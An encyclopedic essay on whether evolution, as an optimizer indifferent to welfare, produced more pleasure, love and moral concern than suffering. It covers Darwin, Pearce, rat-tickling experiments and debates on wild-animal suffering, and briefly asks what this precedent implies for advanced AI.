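# Evolution as the source of pleasure, love and moral concern as well as suffering

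## Natural selection, welfare and the argument from precedent

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over the generations. It shaped the nervous systems of animals, and so produced hunger, fear and pain, but also pleasure and the bonds between parents and young. It also produced at least one species whose members sometimes go to great trouble to relieve the suffering of strangers and of other animals. Natural selection had no aim in doing so. People disagree about whether this history is a reason to hope that other powerful processes that take no account of welfare, such as an advanced AI with badly chosen goals, might also produce something good. Welfare here means how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, and mainly how good or bad its experiences feel.

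### How selection works and what it leaves out

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Biologists measure this reproductive success as fitness, which Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, describe as an average contribution to the next generation's gene pool. For a single genetic variant, fitness is how successfully it is copied into later generations, compared with its rivals.

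Suppose a population holds two variants of a gene, A and B, and a carrier of A leaves, on average, 1.01 copies of it for every copy of B that a carrier of B leaves. In the simplest model, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Over 1,000 generations it grows about 21,000-fold, so if A began as one in 10,000 copies of the gene, it ends as roughly two in three. The calculation depends only on the relative rate of copying, so how the carriers feel can affect the result only by changing that rate.

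Because fitness is relative, selection can leave everyone worse off. The biologist Richard Dawkins gives the example of forest trees in *God's Utility Function* (1995). If all the trees stayed short, they would get the same sunlight while growing much less wood, but any variant that grew slightly taller would gain an advantage over its neighbours, so the whole forest ends up tall. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008) that a species can even evolve to extinction this way.

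Dawkins also imagines a gene that tranquillises a gazelle just before the killing bite. A gazelle in a cheetah's jaws will have no more young, so the gene would gain no copies by sparing it agony, and Dawkins concludes that gazelles probably die in pain and terror. Pain helped the animal survive earlier in its life, but selection never favoured switching it off at the end. A gene that made the last minute worse would gain no copies either. Natural selection is therefore an indifferent optimizer, meaning a process or agent that selects strongly for some result and gives no weight to welfare, for or against. This makes it a very different precedent from a process that worked to cause pain.

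### Pain and pleasure as guides

No animal can perceive its own fitness, which depends on things like the size of the next generation's gene pool. According to Moncoucy and colleagues, animals instead have valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, which works as a private and approximate stand-in for fitness. Thirst feels worse the longer it lasts, so an animal drinks without needing to know why water matters.

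Valence also lets an animal weigh different kinds of things against each other. *Levels of Valence* (2013) describes experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and colleagues in which volunteers on a treadmill rated the discomfort in their legs and chest separately. When they could later set the speed to suit the slope, or the slope to suit the speed, their choices followed the sum of the two ratings. In another study, how long people would hold a painful position fitted a simple sum of pain and money.

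The pain of injury is a useful signal. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) reports that people born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints and die early. Some of the damage comes from sitting still, because they lack the discomfort that makes other people shift their weight. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes a British girl who bit her own fingers while teething and showed no distress. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, which delayed the X-ray by weeks. By five she had learned to stop biting her fingers, but only because adults had reasoned with her.

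Researchers have added experimental evidence from squid to clinical cases like hers. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) describes how injured squid grew warier and fled sooner from an approaching sea bass. Injured squid given an anaesthetic lost this wariness, and the fish caught them more often. This suggests that a genetic variant that dulled the response to injury would tend to disappear as predators caught its carriers.

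Sweetness is an example of a pleasure shaped by evolution. The gene T1R2 helps build the receptor that mammals use to detect sugar. Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, searched more than 1,500 vertebrate genomes and found that 63 of 117 carnivorous mammal species lack this gene. They counted 17 separate losses on carnivorous branches of the mammal family tree, six on herbivorous branches and two on omnivorous ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, note that cats show no preference for sugar and may be unable to taste it. These losses probably occur because selection stops removing mutations that break the gene once an animal has no use for sugar.

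The ability to taste sweetness seems to be lost when it isn't useful and to evolve again when it is. Birds lost it, and some later regained it. They descend from meat-eating dinosaurs and have no T1R2, but *The avian taste system* (2023) reports that some lineages later began to eat nectar and fruit, and that mutations in their receptor for savoury taste made it respond to sugar instead. Hummingbirds now strongly prefer sugar.

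None of this evidence proves conscious feeling. A receptor detects sugar, and an eager hummingbird values it, but the bird may not enjoy the taste. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) distinguishes valuing from feeling, since an animal's nervous system can rank outcomes as good or bad and act on the ranking without any conscious feeling. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious machinery could in principle do the same job, though they think evolution used feelings. People, at least, plainly have these feelings, which match what helped or harmed human ancestors far too closely to be a coincidence.

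### Drives are not a desire for fitness

Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, but it did not build creatures that want fitness. Organisms instead carry out adaptations, which are drives and habits that spread because they raised fitness in the past. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point in a 1992 essay, and Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) popularised it. For example, a taste for sugar and fat led ancestral humans to scarce calories, and the same taste now leads their descendants to ice cream.

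Contraception is the clearest example. A creature that cared only about copying its genes would see no point in sex that could not lead to a child. People went to the trouble of inventing such sex. UN DESA (2025), the United Nations department that tracks population, counts 871 million users of modern contraceptive methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Over the same years average fertility fell from 2.9 births per woman to 2.2, and more than two thirds of humanity now lives where the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady when few children die. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), conclude that humanity as a whole is now probably below replacement for the first time. (The UN's central projection puts that crossing about two decades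 away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).)

Low birth rates are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because fitness is relative and parents who invest heavily in two children could in principle have more grandchildren than parents who neglect six. But many couples could comfortably raise another child and don't because they would rather travel, work or sleep, not because they are trying to have more grandchildren.

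Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains mostly by the order of events why selection did not directly build in a desire to spread one's genes. Brains that learned from rewards came many millions of years before brains that could reason about reproduction, and the concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old. A simple brain can use a reward for eating fat in autumn because the reward affects behaviour immediately, even though its connection with offspring next summer is remote. When brains became able to reason, they used reasoning to get the rewards that already existed. Yudkowsky allows that selection might produce true fitness-seekers if it ran for long enough, in which case the present gap between what people want and what spreads their genes is temporary.

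Much of what people value lies in that gap, including music, adopted children and friendships that bring no advantage. Moncoucy and colleagues describe how an experience that began as a signal can become something an animal seeks for its own sake. The results can also be bad. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, cites refined sugar and drugs, which can hijack the reward system and so bring more suffering than pleasure.

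### Pleasure, attachment and moral concern

Hopeful accounts of evolution tend to treat pleasure, attachment and moral concern as if they necessarily occurred together. Attachment here means a lasting bond to a particular individual, with distress at separation and comfort in reunion. Moral concern means caring about the welfare of others, including strangers and other species, for their own sake.

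Pleasure could exist without love or moral concern, and perhaps does in octopuses, if they feel anything. Octopuses are generally not social, and Mather infers that they get nothing pleasant from one another's company. They do seem to value food and shelter. In one careful study they chose crabs over clams by four to one, although the crabs took more energy to prepare and yielded less. Females guard their eggs, but this doesn't amount to a bond with a particular animal.

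Attachment does not guarantee moral concern, since a creature can be devoted to its own young and take no interest in anyone else's. In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky explains a mother's love by shared genes and friendship by the value of reliable allies. For someone like Gandhi he gives a longer explanation, in which people who already have some empathy and sense of fairness, and who can argue about what ought to be done, reach the general principle that one should not hurt people. A process could produce the early stages of this development without reaching that principle.

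Pleasure, attachment and moral concern also differ in how they affect welfare. A pleasure is good for whoever feels it. Attachment, by definition, brings grief as well as comfort. Moral concern may not feel pleasant, and most of its value depends on whether those who have it act effectively.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's essay ends by looking back from the far future on "lovers created by something that did not love". It is a short step from there to an inference about other cases. Set out as premises, the argument from precedent runs like this:

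1. Natural selection is an indifferent optimizer.
2. Natural selection nevertheless produced pleasure, attachment and moral concern, along with suffering.
3. It did so for reasons that apply to indifferent optimizers quite generally, and not through some accident of life on Earth.
4. The other process in question resembles natural selection in the respects that mattered.
5. Therefore that process will probably produce such things too.

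Few people dispute premise 1, and premise 2 is secure at least for human beings, so whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 has some support, since any agent with many needs has to rank its options somehow, and agents who live among others often gain by cooperating. However, Yudkowsky's essay supports the argument less than its closing lines suggest. It traces romance, honour and true altruism to the particular circumstances of hunter-gatherer life, which is a reason to doubt that they would appear elsewhere. Yudkowsky also warns against marvelling at the result, because humans judge evolution's products with values that evolution gave them, so some approval was bound to follow. The match between what evolution made and what humans admire is therefore no sign of a tendency towards the good, though this does not make love worthless.

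The phrase "such things" in the conclusion is ambiguous between claims of very different strength. One is that indifferent optimization yields some good. A single case shows that this can happen, and if other agents also need felt valence to choose between actions, then some pleasure is a reasonable guess. This claim is compatible with any amount of misery. It predicts a mixed outcome, with substantial good and bad experience, whichever is larger.

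The claim that indifferent optimization yields more good than bad is much bolder, and premise 2 is not about quantities. Darwin judged that happiness prevails among animals. Gloor suspects that background states such as hunger and anxiety tend to be negative, but thinks that general evolutionary reasoning cannot settle the balance and that close study of individual animals' lives would be a better guide. The balance also depends on how one weighs pain against pleasure. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* addresses an evolutionary challenge to these views. On this objection, a deadly injury typically reduces an animal's number of offspring by more than one mating increases it, so selection may have led people to feel suffering too strongly and give it too much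 weight.

Finally, the argument might support the claim that indifferent optimization yields agents who later improve the balance of enjoyment and suffering. This can be true even if the claim about net good is false. If wild animals suffered more than they enjoyed for half a billion years, and one species then learned to prevent most of that suffering, the total up to that point would be dreadful, but the precedent would still be encouraging in an important way. However, the argument then depends entirely on moral concern, the product of evolution with the longest and most particular history, and on those who feel it having the power to act.

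### Where the positions part

Optimists argue that pleasure, attachment and moral concern grew out of pressures that many indifferent optimizers would share, which makes evolution an encouraging precedent. Pessimists argue that evolution has produced more suffering than good, so a repetition would be bad even if it also produced love. Sceptics argue that one history predicts little, because the good products depended on conditions that might not recur.

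The disagreement comes down to these questions:

- Does selection favour pleasure as readily as pain, in intensity and duration as well as in number of occasions?
- How much happiness, if any, makes up for a given amount of suffering?
- Which conditions produced attachment and moral concern, and how special were they?
- Has moral concern reduced suffering so far, once animals count?
- How much can a single history show, when only histories that produce observers have anyone in them to draw the lesson?
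- How closely do other optimizers, AI training included, resemble natural selection in what they select for and in the kind of agent they build?

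## The case that the precedent is hopeful

There are two hopeful readings of evolution. One goes back to Charles Darwin, who argued that natural selection tends to make animals happy on the whole, because misery makes them worse at living. The other comes mainly from the British philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that nature is cruel but that evolution has also produced a species able to end suffering. A person can accept either argument and reject the other.

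### Darwin on pleasure as the habitual guide

In *My Religious Belief* (Darwin, 1958), a passage of his autobiography, Darwin judged that happiness "decidedly prevails" over misery among sentient beings as a whole, and he tried to show that natural selection would lead us to expect this. He noted that some writers doubted it because they were so struck by the amount of suffering in the world.

Darwin first argued that if all the members of a species habitually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed, and he saw no reason to think that this had often happened. He was probably right, but the argument rules out only misery severe enough to stop animals from breeding. It also doesn't apply to animals that die before they are old enough to mate, which in many species is most of them.

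Darwin then argues that natural selection would make pleasure a more common motive than suffering. Suffering can drive an animal to do what is useful, as hunger and fear do, and pleasure can draw it, as in eating and mating. The search for food involves both. But prolonged suffering "causes depression and lessens the power of action", although it is well suited to guarding against a great or sudden danger. Pleasure can continue without this effect, and it stimulates the animal to do more. An animal driven mostly by pain would therefore be sluggish and would lose out to one guided from day to day by pleasure, with pain kept for emergencies.

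Darwin concluded that pleasure had become the habitual guide of most or all sentient beings. He cited the pleasures of exertion and daily meals, and especially "the pleasure derived from sociability and from loving our families". Because these pleasures recur so often, he could hardly doubt that together they give most sentient beings more happiness than misery, although many occasionally suffer much.

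This argument is about how often and for how long animals feel pleasure, and has little bearing on intensity. A rabbit might spend a thousand pleasant hours grazing and a few minutes in a fox's jaws. Whether the hours outweigh the minutes depends partly on one's values, and someone with a suffering-focused view may well say they don't.

The claim about time also has exceptions in both directions. A lasting low mood can be useful. In *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025), the philosopher Walter Veit imagines an animal that meets a predator whenever it leaves its burrow, and so does better to stay inside in a state rather like human depression. The benefit comes entirely from the loss of activity, which Darwin treated as a harm. Lasting pleasure can also reduce fitness. Pearce's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) discusses wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation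 of the brain's pleasure centres, which is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. Pearce expects selection to work against it, because creatures in that state would not want to raise young.

Darwin admitted that his conclusion "would be very difficult to prove". Two paragraphs later he asked what advantage there could be in the sufferings of "millions of the lower animals throughout almost endless time", and he called this suffering a strong argument against an intelligent first cause. He thought natural selection explained both the suffering and the happiness.

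### Modern defenders

In *Animal pleasure and its moral significance*, the biologist Jonathan Balcombe (2009) complains that almost all scholarly discussion of animal sentience concerns pain, stress and distress. He argues that in a conscious animal, desire sets off the search for food, shelter, company and mates, and pleasure reinforces success. He finds the evidence in play, food, sex and touch. In an earlier conference talk, *Pleasurable Kingdom* (Balcombe, 2005), he also argued by analogy that, since humans feel pleasure and other animals show that they can feel pain and distress, it would be odd if those animals had only the unpleasant half of the range. These arguments make it likely that pleasure is widespread, but they don't show how the pleasures of a typical life compare with its pains.

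The philosopher Heather Browning and Veit reply in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) to the view, now common among writers on wild animals, that suffering dominates in nature. They start with deaths. Most predators kill quickly because live prey may escape, and even slow kills usually take minutes. The pain may also be duller than it looks. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy", and noticed his injuries only afterwards. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses the effect. Dawkins was right that a gene for easing a doomed gazelle's pain would gain no copies. But if a temporary block on pain helps some gazelles escape, it may also ease the deaths of those that don't. No one knows how often this happens, and some people who survive attacks report extreme pain and terror.

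Browning and Veit point out that many of the bad feelings in an animal's daily life are paired with good ones. A hungry animal that finds food gets the taste, the feeling of fullness and perhaps some satisfaction from the hunt, and a cold one can curl up in its den. Other pleasures, such as play, courtship and exploration, need no hardship first. Birds' brains release opioids in connection with singing, which suggests that they enjoy it. Browning and Veit also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys existing will try harder to stay alive. This last idea is speculative but important, since a small constant pleasure would add up over a lifetime. The pairing of hunger with the pleasure of eating also fails for animals that starve.

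They also question how much prey animals fear. Prey feed and breed differently when predators are nearby, but an animal can be cautious without feeling constantly afraid, just as people look both ways before crossing a road. Chronic stress suppresses the immune system, so selection should tend to limit it. This resembles Darwin's claim that long suffering weakens an animal, but adds a physiological mechanism.

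The hardest case for them is the huge number of animals that die soon after birth. They borrow an example from the philosopher Oscar Horta, who thinks that suffering predominates. A cod can produce two million eggs, and in a stable population about two of the young survive to adulthood. Horta supposes that a tenth of the eggs hatch, discounts the total by another factor of ten because the young may not be sentient, and allows ten seconds of suffering for each. That gives 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. Browning and Veit score the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the survivors' lives at just 0.1 out of 100 on the good side, and happiness still wins. (They put the margin at more than eight to one, but their figures work out at about five to one.)

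The result depends heavily on the inputs. Without the discount for doubtful sentience, suffering wins by two to one. If one then raises the survivors' lives from 0.1 to 1, happiness wins again by five to one. Nobody knows how good an adult cod's life is, or whether a newly hatched one feels anything. The calculation does show that a majority of bad lives need not mean a majority of bad experience, because the bad lives may be very short. Browning and Veit claim no more than that net happiness is at least as plausible as net suffering, and they say that without better data both sides are trading intuitions. (Formal models of the balance don't settle it either.)

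### Tickled rats

Some of the best experimental evidence for joy in animals comes from rats. Adult rats make long calls at around 22 kilohertz when they are frightened or defeated, and short chirps at around 50 kilohertz during play and other contact they seek out. Both are too high for people to hear, so when the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf began tickling young rats in the 1990s, they listened through a bat detector. *Nature* rejected their paper in 1997, after one reviewer complained of "rather bad experiments". They published it in a book two years later, and it reappeared as *Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2010).

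In the first experiment, researchers tickled 31 young rats on the front of the back, on the rear of the back and then all over, while a listener who did not know the conditions counted chirps. Tickling all over produced the most chirps, followed by the front of the back and then the rear. Before puberty, rats that made more playful contact with other rats tended to chirp more when tickled, with a correlation of about 0.5. In another test, an experimenter rested a hand in the far corner of a box and tickled any rat that came within two inches. The 21 rats took 19.2 seconds on average to approach the first time, and 6.9 seconds by the fifth.

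Panksepp and Burgdorf also taught rats to associate a coffee-scented hand with tickling, and the rats soon chirped at the hand alone. A control group that experienced the hand and the tickling at separate times also chirped somewhat more, so part of the effect was general excitement. Bright light reduced the chirping, and a little cat fur in the bedding reduced it even more.

Chirping at a hand does not prove enjoyment, so researchers later looked for other signs. In *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats*, Burgdorf and Panksepp (2001) found that rats would work to be tickled and preferred places where it had happened. In *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward*, Panksepp and Burgdorf (2000) bred separate lines of rats that chirped a lot and a little in only four generations. The high-chirping rats also played more. The breeding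 result means that the tendency to chirp is heritable and that selection can act on it, as Darwin's argument requires.

The most careful test came from another laboratory. Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, trained 16 male rats to dig for food in two different materials, one presented just after 30 seconds of tickling and the other after a control procedure. Given a choice later, the rats preferred the material they associated with tickling, and the strength of each rat's preference closely tracked how much it had chirped (a correlation of 0.89). So the calls seem to reflect how good the experience was, not just whether it was good. Some rats did not seem to like being tickled. How fast a rat approached the hand was not significantly related to its chirping or its preference. This makes the older approach test look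 less informative, although 16 rats are too few to rule out a moderate link.

In *Rat tickling* (2017), LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues reviewed 56 experiments, 22 of which had a control group. Tickling generally increased the 50-kilohertz calls and reduced signs of anxiety, but the experimenters too rarely reported what they had done to prevent bias. More than half of the experiments used rats that lived alone, and Panksepp and Burgdorf had found that such rats chirp much more than rats with companions. Some of the pleasure may therefore be relief from loneliness. The cat fur is another reason for caution about wild rats, which presumably smell predators more often than laboratory rats do. Together, the experiments make a strong case that rats have something like joy in play, but they don't show how much of it wild rats get.

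### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

Pearce's argument is about the future, so it doesn't depend on whether pleasure has outweighed suffering so far. In *Conservation Biology Versus Compassionate Biology*, Pearce writes that suffering has been inseparable from life on Earth since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution that began about 540 million years ago. Humans can now rewrite their own genes, and he expects them to abolish experience below "hedonic zero", the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad, throughout the living world. He describes this as a major evolutionary transition. If he is right, the most important thing natural selection has done is produce a species that can make this change.

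*The Abolitionist Project*, which Pearce adapted from talks he gave in 2007, explains how this might work. He argues that wealth and social reform can't abolish suffering by themselves, because each person's mood tends to return to a partly inherited set point. Electrodes and drugs could raise it, but he prefers genetic engineering. People would still have better and worse moods, all of them pleasant, and the differences would guide behaviour as pain and pleasure do now. He argues that an agent must be able to tell that one option is worse than another, but that the worse option doesn't have to hurt. As evidence that this is possible, he cites a small minority of people who are extremely happy nearly all the time and are still energetic and responsive to what happens around them.

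The plan extends to other species. Meat grown from cells would replace farmed animals, and people would redesign ecosystems, edit the genomes of vertebrates and control wild populations with contraception. Pearce first set out these ideas in 1995 in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a BLTC Research manifesto that calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

Pearce assumes surprisingly little about motive. For humans he relies mainly on parents, most of whom would choose a cheerful temperament for their children if they could, though he concedes that this is not a rigorous argument. Parents have no such interest in wild mice or fish, so for other animals he relies on what he calls the Principle of Weak Benevolence. Most shoppers, he says, will buy free-range eggs if battery eggs are a penny cheaper, but sales fall off sharply if the difference is 20 pence. People will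 therefore help other creatures when helping costs them almost nothing. This is a believable view of human nature, and it means that the fate of most sentient beings depends on price. It also ignores people who would object to the project itself, for instance because they value wildness. (How far moral concern has reduced suffering up to now is a separate question.)

The assumptions about power are much more demanding. Pearce's project assumes that suffering can be removed without losing its useful functions. Veit doubts this because positive and negative feelings evolved to be traded off against each other, and he cites the philosopher Kyle Johannsen's remark that anti-anxiety drugs can blunt emotions generally. In an update to the project, Pearce (2026) points to Jo Cameron, a retired teacher with a rare mutation who feels very little pain or anxiety and has lived an ordinary life. Her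 case is encouraging, but it is only one, and the people around her can tell her when she is bleeding. The injured squid that lost their wariness under anaesthetic were more likely to be eaten. Wild animals with dulled pain would probably be at a similar disadvantage to unedited rivals, unless they had a painless warning system that worked as well or people protected them indefinitely. Browning and Veit add that large interventions in ecosystems often have unexpected effects, which could include the loss of pleasures that nobody had counted.

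Pearce's argument also depends on there being enough time. In 2007 he expected suffering to become optional over the next few centuries. Pearce (2009), in a blog post also called *The Abolitionist Project*, repeated the manifesto's prediction that the last unpleasant experience in the world will be a precisely dateable event within the next thousand years or so. The 2026 version puts work on wild animals mostly after 2060. It concedes that nothing close to the necessary social effort has followed, and that governing the project may be harder than the science. A delay of a few centuries would hardly affect the argument, because even a thousand years is very short compared with the history of animal life, but a collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of interest would. The improvement also has to persist, because a few happy centuries would count for little against hundreds of millions of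 years of suffering.

### What would have to carry over

Darwin's argument applies to another optimizer only if that optimizer builds agents that feel and steers them by their feelings. Veit thinks felt pleasure and pain were close to necessary for the evolution of complex animals, but grants that nobody has shown an agent must feel to choose well. Pearce observes that a robot can avoid corrosive acid without being in agony. An optimizer that built only unfeeling agents would produce neither happiness nor suffering.

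If the agents did feel, the hopeful case would also require misery to make them worse at whatever the optimizer selected for. Long suffering weakens animals because of how their bodies work. If some other kind of agent performed just as well in misery as in contentment, selection for performance would favour neither state. The agents' feelings would also need to affect how many of them there were. Darwin argued that miserable animals would neglect to breed, but misery need not reduce numbers when somebody else controls the breeding, as when farmers produce billions of chickens a year whether or not the birds enjoy their lives.

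Pearce's argument requires at least some of the agents to care a little about the welfare of others, and to have the power to act on that concern once doing so requires little sacrifice. The optimizer must also leave them free to act. Natural selection has no foresight and changes a species only over many generations, so people could invent contraception and gene editing long before selection could respond. An optimizer that could detect that its products were departing from its goal, and correct them quickly, might remove their concern for others before it had done any good.

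## The case that suffering is the larger product

Pessimists about evolution can accept that rats enjoy play and that mothers love their young. They hold that these feelings spread because they helped to copy genes, and that natural selection favoured distress for the same reason and on a larger scale. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, describes wellbeing and suffering as helping an organism keep its body in order and pass on its genes. On this account, the balance between them depends on how much food and safety are available. Selection favours animals that leave as many descendants as they can, so more come into existence than resources can support, and many of the survivors live by eating others. Horta borrows Schopenhauer's test of comparing the feelings of an animal devouring another with those of the animal being devoured, but admits that it is crude, since animals have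 other pleasures and pains.

Pessimists explain moral concern in a similar way. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks humans are much more empathetic than the average animal, and attributes this partly to parental impulses and partly to trade. If empathy spread because it was useful to parents and trading partners, selection did little to extend it to other animals, nearly all of which are neither kin nor allies.

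The best-known argument for the pessimistic view is about early death. Some mammals and birds have few young and look after them, but most animals have many and give them little or no care. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, gives the figures of 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for a bullfrog and about 8,500 for an American lobster. As with the cod, nearly all the young die, many of them by starving or in a predator's mouth, and those that can feel by then have had little time to enjoy anything. Horta calls this suffering a by-product, because it has no use in itself but comes with a way of breeding that spreads genes very successfully. He grants that many of the young may not be sentient and that their suffering is brief, but he thinks the numbers are large enough to outweigh both points. (The cod calculation can come out either way on different assumptions.)

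### Would selection turn down useless pain?

Lukas Gloor's case relies less on infant deaths. In his February 2026 post, *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, he mainly argues against a reassuring idea he calls the Evening Out Argument, which grew out of a correction to a formal model by Yew-Kwang Ng and Zach Groff. According to this argument, suffering uses some of the body's resources but is useful because animals learn from it to avoid harm. If a harm is so common that an animal can hardly avoid it, the animal learns little from intense suffering and uses a lot of resources, so selection should make the suffering milder. Gloor compares suffering to an alarm, which can be very loud if it rarely rings but would be wasteful if it rang all the time. If the argument worked, the most common deaths in nature might also be among the least painful.

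Gloor thinks it may work for adult mayflies. They live for only a day or two, which they spend mating, so an adult with a damaged leg has little to gain from protecting it. There are also reports of praying mantises that went on feeding or mating despite severe injuries. These are mostly anecdotes, though, and the insects may have been suppressing pain they could otherwise feel.

Sea turtles are different because, although a turtle can have hundreds of offspring and most die early, one that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its limbs throughout. Every turtle that breeds is a survivor, so selection shapes the capacity for pain to suit a long life. Gloor sees no reason why selection would delay the onset of pain until the most dangerous stage was over. How much a survivor gains from pain therefore matters much more than the likelihood of an early death. This removes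 one easy objection to the argument from early death, but it doesn't show that a hatchling's nervous system is developed enough to feel much.

### Hunger, fear and the many ways to be wrong

The Evening Out Argument also treats suffering as a way of learning. A burn teaches an animal to avoid fire, and after that more pain adds little. Hunger, however, makes an animal look for food now, so it has to return whenever the body runs short. An animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging. Gloor similarly argues that fear must persist, because prey that relaxed under constant danger would be easier to catch. He describes prey in areas with predators as anxious and watchful even when no predator is near. He also points out that prey species have more total body mass than predators, since energy is lost at each step up the food chain, so their psychology accounts for a large share of experience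 in the wild.

Browning and Veit's doubt that cautious animals are constantly afraid applies here too. Even if hunger and fear have to persist, they need not be very unpleasant. A hungry animal has to feel worse than it would if it ate, but Pearce's proposal to guide behaviour by differences between better and worse moods would meet that requirement without any misery. Selection would not have favoured either the pleasant or the unpleasant version, unless real distress motivates animals better.

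Gloor next argues that background states probably lean towards the negative because there are more ways for a body to be wrong than right. He cites Anni Leskelä's essay on whether social animals suffer more, which describes suffering as typically the mental side of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps things like temperature and blood volume within healthy limits. An animal feels thirst when its blood volume starts to drop, pain when a wound opens and sickness when it has swallowed something toxic. If a threat is predictable enough, the distress comes in advance, so an animal can suffer even when the harm never comes. People, for example, often feel uneasy in the dark or at a great height, although neither does any damage in itself.

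Suppose an animal has ten needs and meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten only about 60% of the time, and with twenty needs the figure falls to 36%. So an animal that does well on every need can still have something wrong most of the time. However, a small shortfall may cause only mild discomfort, and a slightly cold animal with food and company may feel good on the whole. The number of possible bad states also doesn't determine how much time an animal spends in them. Many body temperatures would harm a mammal, but a healthy one spends almost all its life near the right temperature.

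This argument depends less on the details of life on Earth than Gloor's others do. It would apply to any feeling agent with many needs, if unmet needs felt unpleasant to it and met needs did not feel equally pleasant.

### Suffering that serves no function

Some suffering doesn't help the animal. Primates can remove external parasites by grooming, and some other mammals by rolling in dust, but no behaviour will remove a parasite deep inside the body. Parasites often benefit from keeping their host alive, so the pain and weakness can last a long time. Selection also acts weakly on what happens to an animal after it has reproduced, so a gene that leads to painful arthritis in old age can spread almost as well as one that doesn't. In both cases, Gloor argues, protecting the animal from the malfunction would reduce its reproductive success more than letting it suffer.

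He thinks pleasure has no equally common counterpart. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, so selection doesn't eliminate the pain, but it does eliminate chronic bliss, which would have the same drawback as wireheading. This is a good reply to Darwin, who was right that prolonged suffering weakens animals but seems to have underestimated how much they can bear and still leave offspring.

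However, the asymmetry applies only to bliss that destroys motivation. Selection would not work against a cheerful animal that ate, fled and mated as well as its rivals. Pearce's examples of people who are extremely happy and still responsive suggest that such a temperament is possible, at least in humans. Old age probably adds little to total suffering, because so few wild animals reach it. Parasites are a more serious problem because they also infect the young.

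Gloor gives two further reasons why animals might suffer more than an efficient design would require. First, evolution can't start from scratch. Many humans have bad backs because our spines were inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs, and the systems that produce feelings may contain similar leftovers. Second, conditions change faster than animals can adapt, and a random change to a well-adapted animal's surroundings is more likely to hurt it than help it. Domestic cats, for instance, descend from wildcats of the warm Near East and North Africa and are often a little cold in ordinary homes. Gloor allows for exceptions and finds it hard to see how modern humans are worse off than their distant ancestors.

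### The costs of attachment

If Leskelä is right that distress follows from unmet needs, attachment to a companion gives an animal another need that can go unmet. A young monkey needs its mother nearby much as it needs warmth, and when she is missing, distress makes it call and search for her. A young animal that didn't mind separation would be more likely to die, so selection favours the distress along with the bond.

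*Animal Grief* (2015), a review of evidence from neuropsychology and biology, concludes that attachment and the separation distress it causes are at the core of grief in all animals, including humans. Calling and searching can bring back a mother who has wandered off, but not one who has died. The distress continues anyway, just as a gazelle's pain continues after it can no longer escape.

Some philosophers would not call this grief. Millar notes that many species seem to show prolonged distress after losing a companion or relative, but that grief is often thought to require understanding that the other is dead or that death is final. On this view, animals may feel only sadness or separation anxiety. The distinction matters more for defining grief than for welfare. An animal that doesn't understand death is spared knowing that its companion will never return, but it may keep waiting for it.

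Social needs can be very strong. In tests described in VIN's *Emotional Pain*, most monkeys chose a social companion over food, even after 22 hours without eating. VIN takes this to suggest that most of them found being without company more unpleasant than being without food. But they might equally have chosen company because they enjoyed it, and the test can't easily separate that motive from a wish for relief. The need also varies between species. Adult male orangutans roam alone until they look for a mate, according to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, so they probably mind solitude less than monkeys do.

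Animals that care about others can also be afraid for them, as a parent can be for its young. One hypothesis is that sociality also made physical pain worse. *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?* discusses the idea that pain evolved partly as a way to get help, and one commenter on the post infers that animals would then suffer more if they were more social and better at communicating. If so, greater pain would have been useful because others cared enough to help. The commenter was only thinking out loud, so this inference deserves little weight.

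Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* finds that animals with more complex emotional lives generally seem to have a wider range of intensity, which would make their best experiences better and their worst ones worse. It also finds no good objective measure of intensity yet. Without one, nobody can say whether the comfort of a bond outweighs the grief it eventually causes, even in one species.

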